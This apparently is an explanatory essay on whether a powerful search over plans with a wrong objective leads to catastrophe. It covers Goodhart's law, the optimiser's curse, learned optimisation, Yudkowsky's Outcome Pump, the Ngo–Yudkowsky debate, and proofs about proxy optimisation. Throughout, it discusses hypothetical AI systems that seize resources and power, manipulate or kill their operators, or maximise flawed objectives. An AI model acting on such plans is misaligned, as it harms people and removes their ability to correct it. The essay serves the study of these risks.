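# Is a powerful search over plans with the wrong goal bound to cause catastrophe, and can such a search be made safe?

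## Plans, search and objectives

A plan is a sequence of actions, or a rule for choosing actions, that aims at some result. A plan search is any process that compares many plans and selects among them by a score. Route finders, chess programs and the AI agents that now write software rely on some form of plan search, which can find plans that no person would have thought of. Some AI safety researchers argue that if the score differs from what people value, a strong enough search will select a plan that scores very well and wrecks whatever the score leaves out. Others agree that the danger exists but think that limits on the search, checks on its results or a better choice of aims can keep most of the benefit.

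Suppose a family uses a booking program to choose a holiday. Each plan is an itinerary of flights, a hotel and daily activities. The program searches by assembling thousands of itineraries and adding up the stars that earlier guests gave to each one's hotel and outings. The total is the program's objective, the score that the search makes as high as it can. The family cares about how much they will enjoy the fortnight, but nobody can type that into a program, so the stars serve as a proxy, an objective that stands in for what people want and differs from it somewhere. For example, some hotels buy fake reviews, and business travellers give five stars to places that bore children.

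The grader is whatever scores the plans. Here it is a formula, but it could also be a travel agent reading the itineraries, or a model trained to predict enjoyment. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the search favours scores higher than an unselected plan would get. An itinerary drawn at random from those families ordinarily book has been under no pressure. The highest-scoring of ten such itineraries has been under a little, and the highest-scoring of ten thousand under much more.

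### The forms that search takes

A game program searches a tree of possible moves, the replies to them, and the answers to those replies. It scores positions some way down the tree, carries the scores back up to the moves available now, and plays the move with the best prospects. Examining more positions does not guarantee better play. According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero examined 80 thousand chess positions a second and Stockfish examined 70 million, yet AlphaZero won their match without losing a game. AlphaZero had learned from playing against itself which lines of play were worth examining. So when something has already filtered the candidates, counting those that remain understates how strongly the search selects.

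A simpler method is to draw many answers from a model, score them all and keep the best. This works well where scoring is quick and reliable. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, notes that methods of this kind have improved bounds on mathematical problems that had been open for decades, because a computer can check each candidate very quickly. In biology, tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* describes how OpenAI and two partners ran thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells, which produced promising leads for scientists to follow up.

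Agents can also search by trial and error. The programmer Andrej Karpathy wrote a 630-line script in which a language model edits the code that trains another model, runs the experiment and keeps the change if the result improves. The Chinese technology outlet 科技行者 reports in *当AI研究员跑了十二周，它学会了什么，又学不会什么* (2026) that engineers on Amazon's book-recommendation team put the script into production in early 2026. Owen and Bye (2026) write in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* that AI can already do this kind of open-ended improvement of a defined metric. But when they asked agents to invent a new training technique, the best attempts reached only 15% of the gain that human researchers had achieved.

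Training a neural network is itself a search over policies, or rules for choosing actions. Each setting of the network's weights, its adjustable numbers, gives a policy, and the training algorithm moves towards settings that score better without explicitly listing the candidates. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) distinguish this outer search from one that may run inside the trained network. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap itself doesn't search. Many trained networks don't either, but training could produce one that generates candidate plans, predicts their results and scores them, if this helps with the task.

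On this account, whether a network searches depends on its internal workings and cannot be determined from its behaviour alone. The boundary between networks that search and those that don't is still unclear. *Defining optimization*, a research agenda on the theory of agents, acknowledges that the field has no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

### Wrong on paper and wrong in training

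The booking program's objective was wrong as written. The program correctly followed its programmers' instruction to "add up the stars", but stars are not the same as enjoyment.

Suppose the company drops the stars and instead trains a network on holidays that families say they loved, nearly all of which were by the sea. The network might learn to score plans for rest and good company, or it might equally learn to score them for nearness to a beach, and nobody could tell which from the training examples. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a maze in which every door is red during training. An agent rewarded for reaching doors could learn to seek either doors or red things. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that seeks red things will navigate skilfully to those objects instead of the doors.

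Outer alignment is the task of writing down the right objective, and inner alignment is the task of getting a learned search to adopt it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) makes a similar distinction between misspecification and misgeneralisation. It argues that neither ever vanishes completely, because people cannot fully translate what they want into a formula, and even with a perfect formula, limited data, model size and computing time leave the trained system somewhat off target. One of its examples is an image classifier that learned to associate insects with foliage and can fail when an insect appears against another background.

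The distinction matters for repairs, since rewriting the formula does not fix a network that learned something else from it. It matters much less to the people affected, because a search selects plans by the score it actually uses, wherever that score came from. Both kinds of mistake therefore count as bad values, meaning an objective whose best-scoring plans are bad by human standards. An objective can differ from what people want without meeting this definition. A booking program that ignores the colour of the towels does not fully match the family's wishes, but its highest-scoring itineraries may still be excellent.

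The word "catastrophe" is best kept for harm on the scale of humanity that nobody can undo, meaning either extinction or a permanent loss of people's ability to stop and correct the systems they have built. Maier and colleagues mean the latter when they warn of irreversible loss of control. A fortnight in a bad hotel or an airline's bankruptcy would not count. Arguments that the wrong goal leads to catastrophe depend largely on irreversibility. People live with badly chosen objectives all the time, mostly because they can change them after the first bad result.

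### The optimiser's curse

Even an unbiased grader will, on average, overrate the option it scores highest, because selecting the highest score favors options whose value was overestimated. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*. In their example, which the reference entry *Optimizer's curse* reproduces, three options are each worth exactly zero, and an analyst estimates each one with an independent error that has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a person who takes the top option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. With thirty options, the disappointment grows to about two standard deviations, according to a textbook passage that Muehlhauser (2011) quotes in *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*.

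In that illustration there was nothing to gain, because all the options were equally good. Real options differ, so let the true value of an itinerary follow a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation one), where zero is an ordinary holiday. Let the grader's error follow another standard normal distribution, independent of the value. Then

score = true value + error.

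Variances of independent quantities add, so the scores have a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. Gwern Branwen's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives 1.54 as the average for the largest of ten standard normal draws. The best of ten itineraries therefore scores about 1.54 × 1.41, or 2.2, on average.

On average, half of any given score is real value and half is error, because the two have the same distribution and are added with equal weight. The top-scoring itinerary out of ten is therefore worth about 1.1. With ten thousand itineraries, the largest standard normal draw averages about 3.85, so the top score averages about 5.4 and the holiday behind it is worth about 2.7.

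The family that searched harder is more disappointed (2.7 against 1.1), but it also has a much better holiday. Gelman (2026) writes in *The optimizer's curse* that the problem is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. If the scores are equally reliable for every plan, choosing the plan with the highest score is still the best way to use them. The curse alone cannot turn a slightly wrong score into a catastrophe.

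It does more damage when the grader is less reliable about some plans than about others. For normal distributions, the share of a score that one should believe is

1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²),

which gives one half when the spreads are equal. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, simulated a choice among thirty charities whose true effects had a standard deviation of 100 lives. For half of them the errors had a spread of 50, so 80% of the score was believable. For the speculative other half the spread was 200, and the share fell to 20%. A speculative charity came top in 93% of the runs. Ignoring the speculative half altogether would have saved nearly twice as many lives as following the ranking.

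Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each score by its own factor before ranking. This works well in titotal's simulation because titotal knows the spreads, but outside a simulation someone has to estimate them. Yudkowsky objects in *Goodhart's Curse* that a search over a very wide space of options will also select for any large flaw in those estimates.

Yudkowsky also gives a case in which selection does outright harm. Five actions are worth 10 each, and the estimates of them have an error spread of 2. Five more are worth −20 each, with an error spread of 100. Work it through and the highest estimate belongs to one of the bad actions about nine times in ten. Two things had to be true for that to happen: the harmful actions were on the list, and the grader was at its worst on exactly those. An argument for catastrophe needs something similar to hold of catastrophic plans. (Heavy-tailed errors,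 among which enormous mistakes are far commoner than under a bell curve, are another route to harm, as El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*.)

A proxy can fail for reasons other than random error. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control, and the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its familiar wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." IBM once paid programmers by the line of code, which rewards long programs whether or not they are useful. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) lists four mechanisms. In the regressional case, selection favours noise, as in the optimiser's curse. In the extremal case, hard selection leaves the range in which proxy and goal went together. In the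 causal case, proxy and goal share a cause, but neither produces the other. For example, informative answers tend to be long, so a grader may reward length, and selecting on its scores then yields longer answers that are no better. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives this example and also measures how far such selection can go before quality drops. In the adversarial case, the system under selection manipulates the proxy on purpose.

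Opinions differ on how these mechanisms behave under extreme pressure. Yudkowsky expects powerful optimisation to magnify small errors in an objective, but grants that the exact conditions under which it would do so "have not yet been written out in a convincing way".

### Three claims

People who worry about plan search may be asserting any of three things, and evidence for one is often no evidence for the others.

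The strongest version of the claim is that a strong enough search with a wrong objective always selects a catastrophic plan. A single exception would refute this, and exceptions are easy to find unless the claim is restricted. The family that compared ten thousand itineraries using a very noisy score still got a good result. A chess program that scored positions by the number of pawns captured would lose games, but no sequence of chess moves can hurt anybody. A defender can restrict the claim to searches that are far stronger than human planning and that cover plans that act on the world at large. The defender must also define "strong enough" without referring to outcomes, because otherwise any search with a tolerable result could be dismissed as too weak to count as an exception.

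Calling catastrophe the default means that most strong searches would end in catastrophe if people built them in the ordinary way, with no special precautions. A few exceptions would not refute this claim. Good evidence that the objectives people write, and those that training instils, usually rank tolerable plans highest even under heavy optimisation would refute it. Maier and colleagues argue that some gap between intention and result is inevitable, and every objective in the holiday example had one. They also argue that a regime in which further optimisation works against the intention is plausibly the default, which is a separate claim because a gap can exist without it.

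Another claim is that safe search is impossible, meaning that no method can find better plans than people could while keeping the chance of catastrophe acceptably low. A single method that does both would refute the claim, but a search that is harmless because it never recommends anything does not count. Showing that a particular method fails, however thoroughly, does not prove the claim.

Someone can believe that catastrophe is the default and still think safe search is possible. Maier and colleagues come close to this position, since they hold that a principled limit on optimisation would contain the risk. Someone can also consistently believe that catastrophe is not the default but safe search is impossible. Suppose the acceptable chance of catastrophe is one in a million, but unprotected searches end in catastrophe one time in a thousand and nobody can lower that rate. Safe search would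 then be impossible, even though most searches would avoid catastrophe.

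## Thought experiments about dangerous plans

People who say catastrophe is the default outcome often argue from thought experiments about which plans a very strong search would select. In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky described an imaginary wish-granting device called the Outcome Pump. Later versions of the argument use the same reasoning without the device.

### The Outcome Pump

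The pump contains a small time machine that resets time until a chosen outcome occurs. It has no mind or wishes. If someone sets it for heads and tosses a coin, they will see heads. The user can also set a separate chance of a reset for each outcome. If heads triggers a reset 99% of the time and tails 1% of the time, the odds of tails rise from 1:1 to 99:1.

In the story, a fire has trapped the user's elderly mother in a building, and the user is in a wheelchair and cannot go in after her. The pump does not take instructions in English, so the user holds up a photograph for its scanners to find her and sets the chance of a reset to fall as she gets further from the centre of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an emergency button for users who regret a wish, and pressing it almost certainly triggers a reset, but a burning beam crushes the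 user before they can reach it.

If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from an upper window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky argues that further exceptions would not make the wish safe, because people cannot foresee which ones they will need. They judge a request by the plans that come to mind, which rarely include dreadful ones. A neighbour who hears a cry for help might pretend not to hear it, but would never think of blowing up the house. Some early biologists made a similar mistake when they predicted that selection for small populations would produce animals that held back from breeding, whereas laboratory experiments produced cannibals.

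The user wants the mother alive, unburned, not terrified, and still in touch with her friends. The user would accept losing the family dog to save her, though with sadness, but would not trade a stranger's life for hers. Each exception records one such judgement, and there are far too many to enter one at a time. Yudkowsky concludes that "there is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

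He added a note in May 2024, after people had cited the essay as a prediction that AI would fail to understand human values. He wrote that the story is about how much information those values contain, and therefore how much one would have to get an AI to want. A system could correctly predict that the user would hate the explosion and still select it if its objective counted only distance.

How often the pump would actually choose the explosion depends on its settings. It works by rejecting outcomes, so for any two outcomes A and B,

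odds of A against B with the pump = ordinary odds × (1 − reset chance of A) / (1 − reset chance of B).

Suppose that without the pump, a firefighter would carry the mother out one time in ten and an explosion would throw her out one time in a million. The explosion becomes the more likely result only if the pump's settings favour it by more than 100,000 to 1. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, a machine dispenses money, and the user sets a reset chance of 99.999999% for $10 and 99.99999% for $100, which favours the larger sum by only ten to one. If the user had favoured distance in the same proportion, and the explosion threw the mother ten times as far as the firefighter carried her, the firefighter would still carry her out in nearly every case.

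The pump's result depends as much on the ordinary odds of events as on its settings. If only tiny physical accidents can vary in the few minutes available, the most likely way to meet the pump's goal may be a faulty scanner that registers the mother in the street while she is still inside. The story is convincing about what extreme optimisation pressure does to a crude objective, but it doesn't establish that a rescue needs that much pressure.

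### Random plans and listed plans

Rob Bensinger, a colleague of Yudkowsky's at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), later gave a version without a device. Someone draws a plan at random from all those that could be written in some formal language, with shorter plans more likely to come up. They know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as running a fast copy of a human brain on a computer. Bensinger argues that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

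Part of the reasoning is that gathering resources and removing opposition help with almost any ambitious project, a claim with its own proofs and critics. The other part is the preference for short plans. Under the usual weighting, each extra binary digit in a plan's description halves its chance of being selected. If a plan that spares people takes 100 more digits to describe than one that ignores them, the ruthless plan is 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times as likely. On this account, the complexity of human values makes considerate plans rare, just as it made the wish hard to word.

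*What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a partly fictional retelling of a conversation between the blogger Raemon and the alignment researcher John Wentworth, applies similar reasoning to a more practical case. Researchers have built an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, and made it as honest and as easy to inspect as they can. They ask it for a plan to cure cancer. Wentworth pictures a list of every possible plan, ranked by how likely it is to work. Most plans fail. Most of those that work involve acquiring resources and power, and most ways of doing that are bad for people. Wentworth assumes nothing about the oracle's goals, because the danger comes from the plans on the list.

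People could read the plans and throw away the bad ones, but Raemon doubts that they could always tell which were bad, and points out that they might have to read a great many before reaching a good one. Readers commenting on the dialogue disagreed about how much the rarity of good plans matters. One said that picking out a one-in-a-hundred plan takes about 7 bits of information (7 yes-or-no distinctions), and picking out a one-in-ten-billion plan takes only about 33. A model trained to imitate human judgements could supply those bits by guiding the search. Another reader answered that a person who spent ten hours on each plan would need over 100,000 years to judge a hundred million of them. But people can also say which of two failed plans came closer to working, so the model can start learning long before anyone sees a success. Researchers taught a simulated robot to do a backflip this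 way.

Mistakes by the reviewer are a more serious problem. A reviewer might approve every good plan and, by mistake, one harmful plan in a million. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by a hundred to one, the approved plans will include 10,000 good ones for every harmful one. If harmful plans outnumber good ones by 10⁵⁰ to one, the approved plans will include 10⁴⁴ harmful ones for every good one. Extra checks lower the error rate, but they often miss the same harmful plans. Whether inspection can work therefore depends on how common good plans are among those that reach the reviewer.

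### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the argument runs:

1. Some results are so hard to achieve that only a strong search will find a plan for them.
2. Most plans that would achieve such a result, with simpler plans counting for more, take power and resources at people's expense.
3. Nobody yet knows how to give a search an objective that includes everything people care about, so the objective will not screen out the harmful plans.
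4. A strong search will therefore very probably return a harmful plan.
5. Carrying out that plan does the harm, whether a machine or a person does it.

The conclusion is about probability, so even if every step holds, the argument supports catastrophe as the default outcome but does not show that it is inevitable. Yudkowsky makes the same distinction. In September 2021 he debated the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo in online chats that MIRI published, and the two went over the wording of Ngo's summary of Yudkowsky's position. Yudkowsky wanted "is so general" to read "is by default so general". He also replaced a statement that the search would be very hard to constrain with "I don't currently see how to", which is much weaker than claiming that safe search is impossible.

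### When people carry out the plan

Much of the debate between Ngo and Yudkowsky concerned whether a system would be safer if it only wrote plans down for people to look at, as Ngo proposed, instead of carrying them out. Yudkowsky asked how it would choose which plans to show them. If a superintelligent system designs molecular machines, he said, it makes no obvious difference to safety whether the system sends the DNA sequences straight to a laboratory or a person retypes them into an email. His usual example of a worthless goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. Some courses of action, including ones that kill the programmers, would in fact lead to more paperclips. Any process strong enough to find the best course will find those, whether it is a mind or a malfunctioning time machine.

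Ngo then suggested a planner that works on hypothetical situations. It would produce plans that would achieve a goal in such a situation, without itself pursuing any goal in the real world. Yudkowsky granted that this would be "noticeably less dangerous though still dangerous", if anyone could build it. If somebody gave it a description of the real world and changed nothing else, it would become the dangerous planner again. A text that would kill or corrupt its imaginary readers might also kill or corrupt its real ones. Nate Soares of MIRI, who was moderating, pointed out that describing a plan is still different from executing it. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that a single line of code separates the two.

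One suggestion is to have the machine give people only a short outline of its plan, which leaves less room for hidden harm. Yudkowsky replied that he could easily write a safe program that prints the advice to go and save the world. An outline is worth having only if people could not have thought of it, and to find it the machine must have worked accurately through many complicated facts. Ngo asked whether training could produce a system that spends 99% of its time on the task and 1% on manipulating the people who will carry out the plan. Yudkowsky answered that a system that designs molecular machines and spends 1% of its time on how to kill its operators is lethal. That is persuasive if the system is so far ahead of its operators that 1% of its effort is enough to defeat them. But Ngo was asking about systems only somewhat beyond human ability, and nobody in the exchange showed that 1%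 would be enough for those.

Rohin Shah took up the question in November 2021 while writing up the debate for his *Alignment Newsletter*. At the start of their published exchange, he and Yudkowsky agree that high-impact plans require reasoning about consequences, that such reasoning is a major danger, and that people will build systems capable of it. Shah then lists three disagreements. First, he thinks some measures can make AI safer without solving the problem. If a machine just states its plans, a plan can cause extinction only if it is so complicated that the people carrying it out don't realise where it leads. Devising such a plan takes more intelligence than simply doing harm. Shah thinks there is a fair chance that such measures will hold until AI can help end the danger. Second, he thinks the planning may turn out to have a good enough aim without much special effort. Third, he expects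 people to coordinate to avoid some of the riskiest projects.

Yudkowsky did not accept that a machine that only states plans is a significant improvement. He argued that plans powerful enough for people to save the world with are also dangerous in human hands, and that a machine whose plans are too weak for that is practically useless. By saving the world he meant performing a "pivotal act", a feat that stops everyone else from building a lethal AI. In the debate with Ngo he estimated that the first developers would have between three months and two years to perform one. He also complained that optimists switch examples. When asked how powerful a helpful AI would be, they picture recipes for nanotechnology, but when asked how safe it would be, they picture a hint to a mathematician.

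Shah answered with examples, such as an AI that works out what the parts of another neural network do, or one that looks for inputs that make another system misbehave. Yudkowsky said this kind of work had always been part of the plan, and that he did not expect it to be enough. By then they disagreed mostly about how hard alignment is and how much help from AI it requires. Someone who thinks modest plans can do a lot of good has much less reason to run the search so powerfully that people can no longer follow the results.

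Shah considered whether a planner's aim might be good enough by imagining a system trained on human judgements in everyday, low-stakes tasks. Yudkowsky expects the system's planning skill to carry over to dangerous tasks but its willingness to accept correction to fail there, because nothing in the training resembled those tasks. Shah was not confident that the outcome would be safe or that it would be unsafe. He also asked whether Yudkowsky would have to predict that a person with greatly enhanced intelligence could not write a plan to help an alien civilisation improve its world while leaving the aliens able to correct it. Shah found that prediction strange but did not see how Yudkowsky could avoid it. If such a person could write the plan, strong planning does not by itself make a plan hostile, and the planner's aim matters a great deal.

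### Ngo's list of tasks

Ngo raised a different objection in the comments under the dialogue between Raemon and Wentworth. He replaced "cure cancer" with other tasks and kept the rest of the argument the same. His list began with winning a chess game against a grandmaster, writing a poem as good as Shakespeare's and solving the Riemann hypothesis (a famous problem about prime numbers). It continued with founding a billion-dollar company, curing cancer, founding a ten-trillion-dollar company, taking over the United States, solving the alignment problem and taking over the galaxy.

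The argument clearly fails for chess, since chess programs beat grandmasters and harm nobody. Ngo thought that it very likely fails for the poem and probably for the Riemann hypothesis, but he was willing to concede that it holds for the galaxy. The argument is worded the same way in every case, so where it starts to hold must depend on something it leaves out.

Some readers defended the argument even for chess. An unlimited optimiser told only to beat the grandmaster might drug him. One reader imagined an oracle that advises the player to ask the grandmaster about his trip to Madrid, so that he realises somebody knows about his affair and deliberately loses. Ngo replied that everyone agrees unlimited optimisers are dangerous, but he wanted to know whether the first AI able to do a given task would be.

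Another reader suggested that the danger depends on how difficult a task is and how entangled it is with the real world. Running a large company is both, while solving the Riemann hypothesis is difficult but isolated. Ngo found this sensible but asked why danger should begin at that level of difficulty and not at half or ten times as much. He suggested looking at what a system is comparatively good at. Humans came to dominate the planet without first solving the Riemann hypothesis, because evolution shaped them for something closer to domination than to mathematics. An AI trained mainly on science might solve the hypothesis before it could dominate the planet.

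Yudkowsky had made a partial concession along these lines in the debate. He thought it plausible that people could build a superhuman prover of formal theorems that did not pursue goals in the world. Science worried him more, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and choose experiments for their effects. He compared this to a system that learns to drive red cars. Nearly everything it learns would also work for blue cars, even though it may never have driven one. How far this applies to planning is an empirical question that the comparison doesn't settle.

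### What the weighting does

The weak step in the argument is the premise that most successful plans are harmful. Whether this is true depends on which plans the search can produce and how likely it is to produce each one. A chess program, for example, chooses only among legal moves, so it can't drug or threaten its opponent, however many ruthless ways of winning someone could write down. A commenter on Raemon and Wentworth observed that if there are infinitely many possible plans, "most" has no meaning until somebody assigns them weights.

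Another commenter applied this to the cancer case. If a plan is a recipe for a mixture to inject into a patient, some recipe might contain tiny robots that seize power over the world, carry out a vast research programme and eventually produce a cure. But that recipe would be far more complicated than one for an ordinary drug. A typical bad recipe would kill the patient along with the cancer. If a plan is instead a program that runs on a server, it has to gain some influence over the outside world before it can treat anyone, and from there it is a shorter step to gaining much more.

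The drug recipe also shows a gap in the reasoning about length. The recipe can leave the rest of humanity alone without describing human values, because it does not act on the rest of humanity. Considerate plans need the extra digits only when their effects are wide enough to force a choice between what people value and something else. So the weighting favours ruthless plans in tasks with a wide reach, but may favour harmless ones in narrow tasks, even very hard ones.

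Bensinger's example raises another difficulty. The shortest text that would lead to a running copy of a human brain is probably a program that works out the rest once somebody runs it. Soares gives a reason to expect this in his comments on the cancer dialogue, which is that nobody can write out in advance how to respond to every possible result of every experiment, because the branches multiply too fast. An oracle can therefore fail to find a plan, run out of time or memory, tell people to run another AI that will reason as it goes, or ask for constant observations and issue one unexplained action at a time. Only the last two results are useful, and in both of them safety depends on the system doing the reasoning. Soares allows that a cure for cancer may not need this, since very fast trial and error might be enough. If the random plan kills by starting an AI, the example assumes that an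 AI chosen this way would be lethal. That may well be true, but the example then provides no independent evidence for it.

Actual systems do not draw plans from everything that someone could write. A language model learns from human work, so its base distribution lies close to what people would propose. For cancer, that means laboratory studies, drug trials and grant applications. Training can be described as a random draw from all the networks that fit the data, with some more likely than others. But that description fits every training method, and it does not show whether the likelier networks plan as people do.

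Starting from human proposals does not make strong selection safe. Suppose a model trained on human work proposes a lethal plan one time in a million, and a search picks the proposal with the highest score. If the score is unrelated to lethality, the chosen plan is lethal one time in a million, however many proposals the search compares. If lethal plans always score highest because ruthless plans work better, the best of ten thousand proposals is lethal about 1% of the time, and the best of ten million almost always is. Human training data lowers the starting rate, but the risk after selection also depends on the score and the number of proposals compared.

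This leaves the argument strongest for feats that no human plan has come close to achieving. Bensinger's only condition was that the plan succeeds, but for such a feat that condition alone selects very heavily. Among a million human proposals for copying a brain into a computer, perhaps none would work, so a search for a plan that works would have to look among plans that no person would have written.

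## Proofs about strong search for a slightly wrong goal

In a thought experiment, readers must judge for themselves which plans are common and which ones a score would get wrong. Several researchers have replaced those judgements with explicit assumptions and proved what follows. Their conclusions differ mainly because a goal can be slightly wrong in different ways. A strong search can end very badly if the goal leaves out one thing that people value, misjudges a handful of outcomes, or contains too little information about what people want. But if the goal is off by only a small amount on every plan, even an unlimited search can do little harm.

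### Leaving something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the world by a list of attributes. People always prefer more of each attribute, but every increase uses up part of a fixed budget. Each attribute has a lowest possible level. A robot raises a proxy, which depends on only some of the attributes, until the proxy is as high as the budget allows.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a website that recommends content. Its designers value advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four levels, and the squares of the levels cannot add up to more than 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each level at 5. Suppose the site starts with revenue and engagement at 3 and the other two at 6, a total of 18. Well-being is hard to measure,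 so the designers tell a robot to raise only revenue and engagement. If the robot shifts resources evenly, the total climbs to 20 and then starts to fall. If no level can drop below zero, the robot finishes with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, a total of 14.1. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell simulated every choice of two attributes, and each time the total rose at first and later fell.

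The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the robot has finished maximizing the proxy, and some attribute that the proxy omits is still above its lowest level. The robot could lower that attribute a little and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy includes. This would raise the proxy, so the robot had not finished. Every omitted attribute must therefore end at its minimum, even if the proxy omits only one attribute in a hundred.

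A minimum may be harmless, so this alone doesn't show that the result is bad. In a second theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that optimisation eventually takes the world below any chosen level of value, however low, if two conditions hold. The first is compactness, which here means roughly that a large enough change in any direction either exceeds the budget or makes the world worse than the chosen level. Diminishing returns guarantee this under some technical assumptions. The second is that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Compactness ensures that, among the states within the budget that are at or above the chosen level, one has the highest proxy score. From that state, the robot can still lower an omitted attribute and raise a mentioned one. This gives a higher score than any state at or above the level, so the robot must end up below the level.

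Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* (2026) uses the same model but argues that compactness is the wrong condition. Suppose people value happiness x and beauty y equally, neither can be negative, and the budget requires 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best affordable state has about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. A search that maximises happiness alone ends with happiness at about 4.25 and beauty at zero, which is worse for a society that started with 3 of each but slightly better for one that started with 2 of each. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't explain why only one ends in harm. Because beauty can't fall below zero, the damage is limited, and nothing in the model guarantees that this minimum is low enough for disaster. Compactness also rules out every measure of value that has a worst possible level, although a proxy can do harm even when value has such a limit.

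Neth's replacement condition, Actual Balance, requires that some omitted attribute starts above its minimum and that every feasible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than the start. The society with 3 of each meets this condition, but the society with 2 of each does not. Where the condition holds, the first theorem implies that optimisation eventually leaves people worse off than if they had done nothing. Actual Balance seems a reasonable assumption about many real proxies, but "worse than doing nothing" is a much weaker conclusion than catastrophe. For a catastrophe, the proxy would have to omit something like breathable air, whose lowest possible level would kill everyone, rather than something like the variety of videos on a website. The theorem also covers only the long run, and without further assumptions it doesn't show how soon the harm begins.

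The model covers what Neth calls subset proxies, which count some of the things people value and ignore the rest. Many proxies are of other kinds. Some include everything that matters but weigh it wrongly, for example by giving equal weight to two quantities that deserve different weights. Others measure something that nobody values for its own sake but that usually accompanies something people do value. Neth shows that a relaxed version of the first theorem can cover this last kind.

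Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show two ways the robot could remain useful. If it leaves the omitted attributes unchanged, every gain in a suitably built proxy is a real gain. Alternatively, people can give it a new proxy at regular intervals. New proxies don't protect against a wasteful robot, which might destroy a great deal of one attribute for a tiny gain in another, so the only safe choice is to switch such a robot off at once. But if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly, a proxy made of the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they require guarantees some improvement before the next update. Neth objects that people would have to measure how much each attribute matters in every state, and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

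### One badly misjudged state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) models researchers who train an agent, check that its objective agrees closely enough with human values, and then let it optimise the world. In the simplest version, the world has a finite number of states, each with a value for people and a score in the agent's objective, both between 0 and 1. The agent passes the check if the two numbers differ in no more than a permitted share of the states. An objective counts as catastrophic if maximising it ever more strongly always drives human value down to the value of the worst state.

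Their example is an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. If both trains turn, they crash.

| Setting | Value to people | Agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent's objective is correct for three of the four settings, so it passes any check that allows errors on a quarter of them, but an agent that maximises it will crash the trains.

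The same construction works for any finite world in which people value some states more than others and consider none of them perfect. The objective copies human values, except that it gives the worst state a score of 1. No other state scores as high, so a strong search always ends there. The objective differs from human values on only one state, so in a world of N states it passes any check that permits errors on a share of 1/N or more. Any stricter check would accept only an exact copy of human values. With 20 switches there are 1,048,576 settings, so a check that permits errors on one setting in a million would accept the objective.

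Perfect states offer some protection. If people rated "both trains go straight" at 1, an objective that misjudged only the crash could at most rate the two equally, and a search might choose either. The crash would be certain only if the objective also misjudged the perfect setting, which would make it wrong about half of the settings. In general, if people assign at least three different values, a catastrophic objective must misjudge every perfect state and at least one other state.

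Cross and colleagues prove a harsher result for a world that varies continuously, such as one described by the positions of atoms in a box. The check allows small differences everywhere and large ones only if they are rare. However strict the check is, some catastrophic objective passes it. The proof again starts from the human values and adds a spike at the worst point. The spike is so narrow that a random test almost never lands on it, but a sufficiently strong search will still find its top.

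Their last result addresses one of the gaps that Neth identified. Suppose an agent's objective includes everything that people value and always counts more of each as better, but trades these values off differently than people do. A restaurant agent, for example, might score both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. It will always choose an efficient combination, meaning one where neither can be improved without reducing the other. But for any efficient combination, including the one with the most meals and the least satisfaction, there is an objective of this kind that ranks it highest. So including every value in the objective does not ensure an acceptable result. The result can be as bad as the worst efficient combination.

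These theorems all show that a dangerous objective can pass the check, but not that training is likely to produce one. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this. They describe their spiked objective as not particularly natural, and they expect the most natural objectives that pass a strict check to be good ones. Calculating the probability of a dangerous objective would require knowing how likely training is to produce each objective. An obvious assumption is that training favors simple functions, but the resulting probabilities depend on the language used to measure simplicity.

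Two made-up examples show how much this matters. Suppose training gets exactly one of the four railway settings wrong, with each equally likely, and replaces its score with a random number between 0 and 1. The agent crashes the trains only if the error falls on the crash setting and the number is above 0.9, which happens 2.5% of the time. Now suppose training gets one setting in a thousand wrong in the same way at the junction with 20 switches, where the best setting is still worth 0.9. About a thousand settings then have random scores, about a hundred of them above 0.9, and the search will almost certainly choose one of that hundred. Because the errors fell at random, its choice will be no better on average than a setting picked blindly. The search is still unlikely to choose the very worst setting, so the danger depends on how bad a random setting is.

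### The information a safe objective needs

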